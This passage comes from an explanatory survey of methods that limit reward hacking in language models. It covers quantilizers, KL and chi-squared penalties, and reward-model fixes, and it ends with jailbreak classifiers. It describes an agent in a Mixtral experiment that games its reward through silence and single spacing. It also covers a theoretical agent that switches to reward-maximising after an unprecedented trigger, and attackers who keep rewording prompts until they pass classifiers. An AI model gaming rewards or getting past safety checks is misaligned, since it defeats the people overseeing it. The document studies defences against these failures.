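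Carey tested quantilizers on a car between two hills, a hopping robot and a pinball game, each with a flawed reward. The quantilizers learned by imitating only the highest-scoring human runs. They beat full optimisation in all three tasks, but beat plain imitation only on the hopping robot with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in pinball, the one task where the guarantee applied. The guarantee assumes an exact quantilizer, but these were networks trained on a limited number of runs.

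A common way to use language models, similar to quantilization, is to sample N responses and return the one with the highest score. A response can be returned only if it is sampled, so its probability of being returned is at most N times its probability of being drawn in a single sample. Quality can still fall under this bound. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that, for a broad class of such methods, true quality inevitably rises at first and then declines as selection gets stronger.

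### Close to the imitator, far from the person

All these limits rely on a trustworthy reference distribution. In practice, that distribution is a model trained to predict what people write. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that an agent can stay close to such an imitator and still do things the imitated person never would.

Suppose a person never deletes files without asking. In an unfamiliar situation, an imitator that allows for uncertainty gives deletion without asking a probability of one in 1,000. An agent that always deletes the files without asking then has a divergence of only 6.9 nats from the imitator, but an infinite divergence from the person, who would do this with probability zero. Training an imitator makes the person's behaviour likely under the model, but the model can still give some probability to actions the person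 would never take.

The formal argument concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable prediction rule and gives more weight to shorter programs. Take any program that predicts the person well, and add a clause that makes it pursue maximum reward after some event that has never happened. Both programs make the same predictions until that event, so the data so far can't distinguish them. If the clause adds Δ bits to the program's length, the longer program has at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original. An agent that follows the clause once the event happens therefore diverges from the imitator by at most Δ bits in total, however long it runs.

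For a 100-bit clause, that is about 69 nats, or 0.00007 nats per token over a million tokens, so a per-token limit that looks strict may not prevent the switch. More training data helps only by making simple unprecedented events harder to find, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. The ideal imitator can't be computed, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to any existing model.

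The researchers therefore tested part of the argument on the language model Mixtral. Their agent played a teacher talking to a student, and earned more reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral wrote the student's replies and served as the reference model. The agent had a fixed divergence budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation, instead of a penalty.

The agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and short turns left room for more of them. The first few silences used most of the agent's budget. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing used very little. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more turns. Another language model compared the transcripts and rated the unmodified Mixtral's teaching better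 than the agent's 85% of the time with the smaller budget and 89% with the larger one.

With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always produce any behaviour that the reference model shows in at least one in 22,026 conversations. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that a teacher would repeatedly say nothing to a student in even that share of real teaching conversations. They didn't measure this, and a large collection of text could include damaged transcripts with empty turns. The experiment is stronger evidence that an agent can keep a model in a simple pattern with little divergence than that human data lacks the pattern. It also supports their advice to limit total divergence, since longer conversations with the same total budget contained at least as large a share of silences.

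### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues' own fix is to change the imitator so that it keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. For example, if one model assigns 90% probability to the person replying and 10% to waiting, while another assigns 50% to each, the agent replies with 50% probability and waits with 10%. It asks a person for help with the remaining 40% probability.

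If the set includes a correct model of the person, the imitator gives no action a higher probability than the person would. Staying within a given divergence of the imitator then guarantees staying within the same divergence of the person. The rule resembles Sharma and colleagues' method for hospitals, which leaves a decision to the doctor when there are too few examples. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) shows that the imitator needs only limited help as it learns. But nobody has a practical version for language models. An ensemble might approximate the set of plausible models, though Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend one where errors could be catastrophic.

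### Chi-squared penalties

A chi-squared penalty depends on the average of the ratio π/π_ref, while a KL penalty depends on the average of its logarithm, so the chi-squared penalty rises much faster for responses that the reference model rarely gives. For example, the earlier disaster has a trusted probability of one in 100,000. The table shows the highest probability it could have under any policy that stays at least as close to the trusted distribution as a quantilizer with q = 0.01, as measured by each divergence.

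| What the limit restricts | Value for the quantilizer | Highest possible chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio | 100 | 0.1% |
| Average ratio (chi-squared) | 100 | 3.1% |
| Average log ratio (KL) | 4.6 nats | 46% |

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) adds a chi-squared term to DPO, a standard algorithm that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. The change takes one line. If rewards range from 0 to R, the best policy under the new objective can raise a response's probability by a factor of roughly 1 + R/β, compared with up to exp(R/β) under KL alone. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these factors are 11 and 22,026.

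A larger β would also restrain the KL version, but Huang and colleagues construct a problem in which every β either permits reward hacking or keeps the policy too close to the reference model. The guarantee for their own method depends on how well the data covers the comparison policy, as does Liu and colleagues' theorem for density filters.

They tested both algorithms on summarising online posts with a small language model. The table shows how often GPT-4o chose each model's summary over a baseline.

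| β | Passes through the data | With chi-squared term | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The difference at the standard setting, in the first row, is too small to matter, but the chi-squared version better tolerates bad settings and long training. These preliminary tests measure the quality of one model's summaries, not harmful behaviour.

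### Limits on the states a policy visits

Penalties on actions have the same weakness as support limits that check one action at a time, because small changes can add up to an unfamiliar situation. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore apply the chi-squared divergence to how often a policy visits each combination of state and action. They assume that the reward used in training (the proxy) has a correlation of r with the true reward under a trusted base policy, and prove that

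gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

The gains are relative to the base policy and measured in standard deviations. With r = 0.8 and a divergence of 4, the square root is 1.2, so a proxy gain above 1.2 guarantees an improvement. Designers still have to estimate r, which requires some information about the true reward.

The researchers tested five tasks with flawed rewards. The table gives the median true reward, where higher is better.

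| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on visited states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

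Training without a penalty was disastrous in every task, so even the KL penalty prevented a lot of damage. The advantage of limiting visited states was clearest in insulin dosing, where the flawed reward favoured spending less on insulin. A policy could give slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, a small change in actions, and still push the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

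For a chatbot that gives a single response, limiting visited states is the same as limiting responses, so only the switch to chi-squared matters. The gain from that switch was small, and the experiment used a larger reward model in place of human judgement. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two kinds of limit to differ for models that use tools or hold long conversations. For each method, they chose the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a designer wouldn't normally know. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on their framework.

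### Making the reward more reliable

Other recent fixes try to correct the reward instead of keeping the model close to its reference. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* retrained the reward model to give cautious scores. The policy then did better without a KL penalty than with one, even though it moved far from the reference model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) similarly lowers the scores of uncertain responses before choosing the best of N.

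*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) steers training towards policies whose reward barely changes when the policy changes slightly, because reward models tend to be more accurate for such policies. This worked better than a KL penalty across the paper's experiments, which included mathematics tasks judged by another language model. Distance from the reference model is therefore only a rough guide to where the reward is wrong.

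### Classifiers for requests and answers

A model can stay very close to its reference model and still explain how to make a weapon, if the reference model would have done so. Developers therefore also train classifiers to detect harmful requests and answers. These correspond to the safety critics used for robots, but they assess text and usually don't predict what will happen later. A classifier for weapons advice wouldn't flag a model that stays silent when it should be teaching, so classifiers and staying near the reference model address different failures, and their test results aren't directly comparable.

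*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) added separate input and output classifiers to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, succeeded 86% of the time against a model without classifiers and less than 5% of the time with them. The classifiers increased the share of ordinary user traffic that was refused by 0.38 percentage points.

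*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a newer system that evaluates each answer together with the request, which helps when an answer looks harmless on its own. A classifier that needs little compute first checks all traffic using the model's internal activity, and a stronger combination of classifiers then checks anything suspicious. The system refused about 0.05% of production traffic. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so the rate of false refusals should be lower.

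The newer paper measures missed harm as the number of serious vulnerabilities that hired attackers found per thousand queries, so its results can't be compared directly with the earlier 5%. Neither measure gives the chance that a determined attacker will eventually succeed. Attackers can keep changing a request until it passes, much as a planner finds the harmful actions that a safety critic misses.
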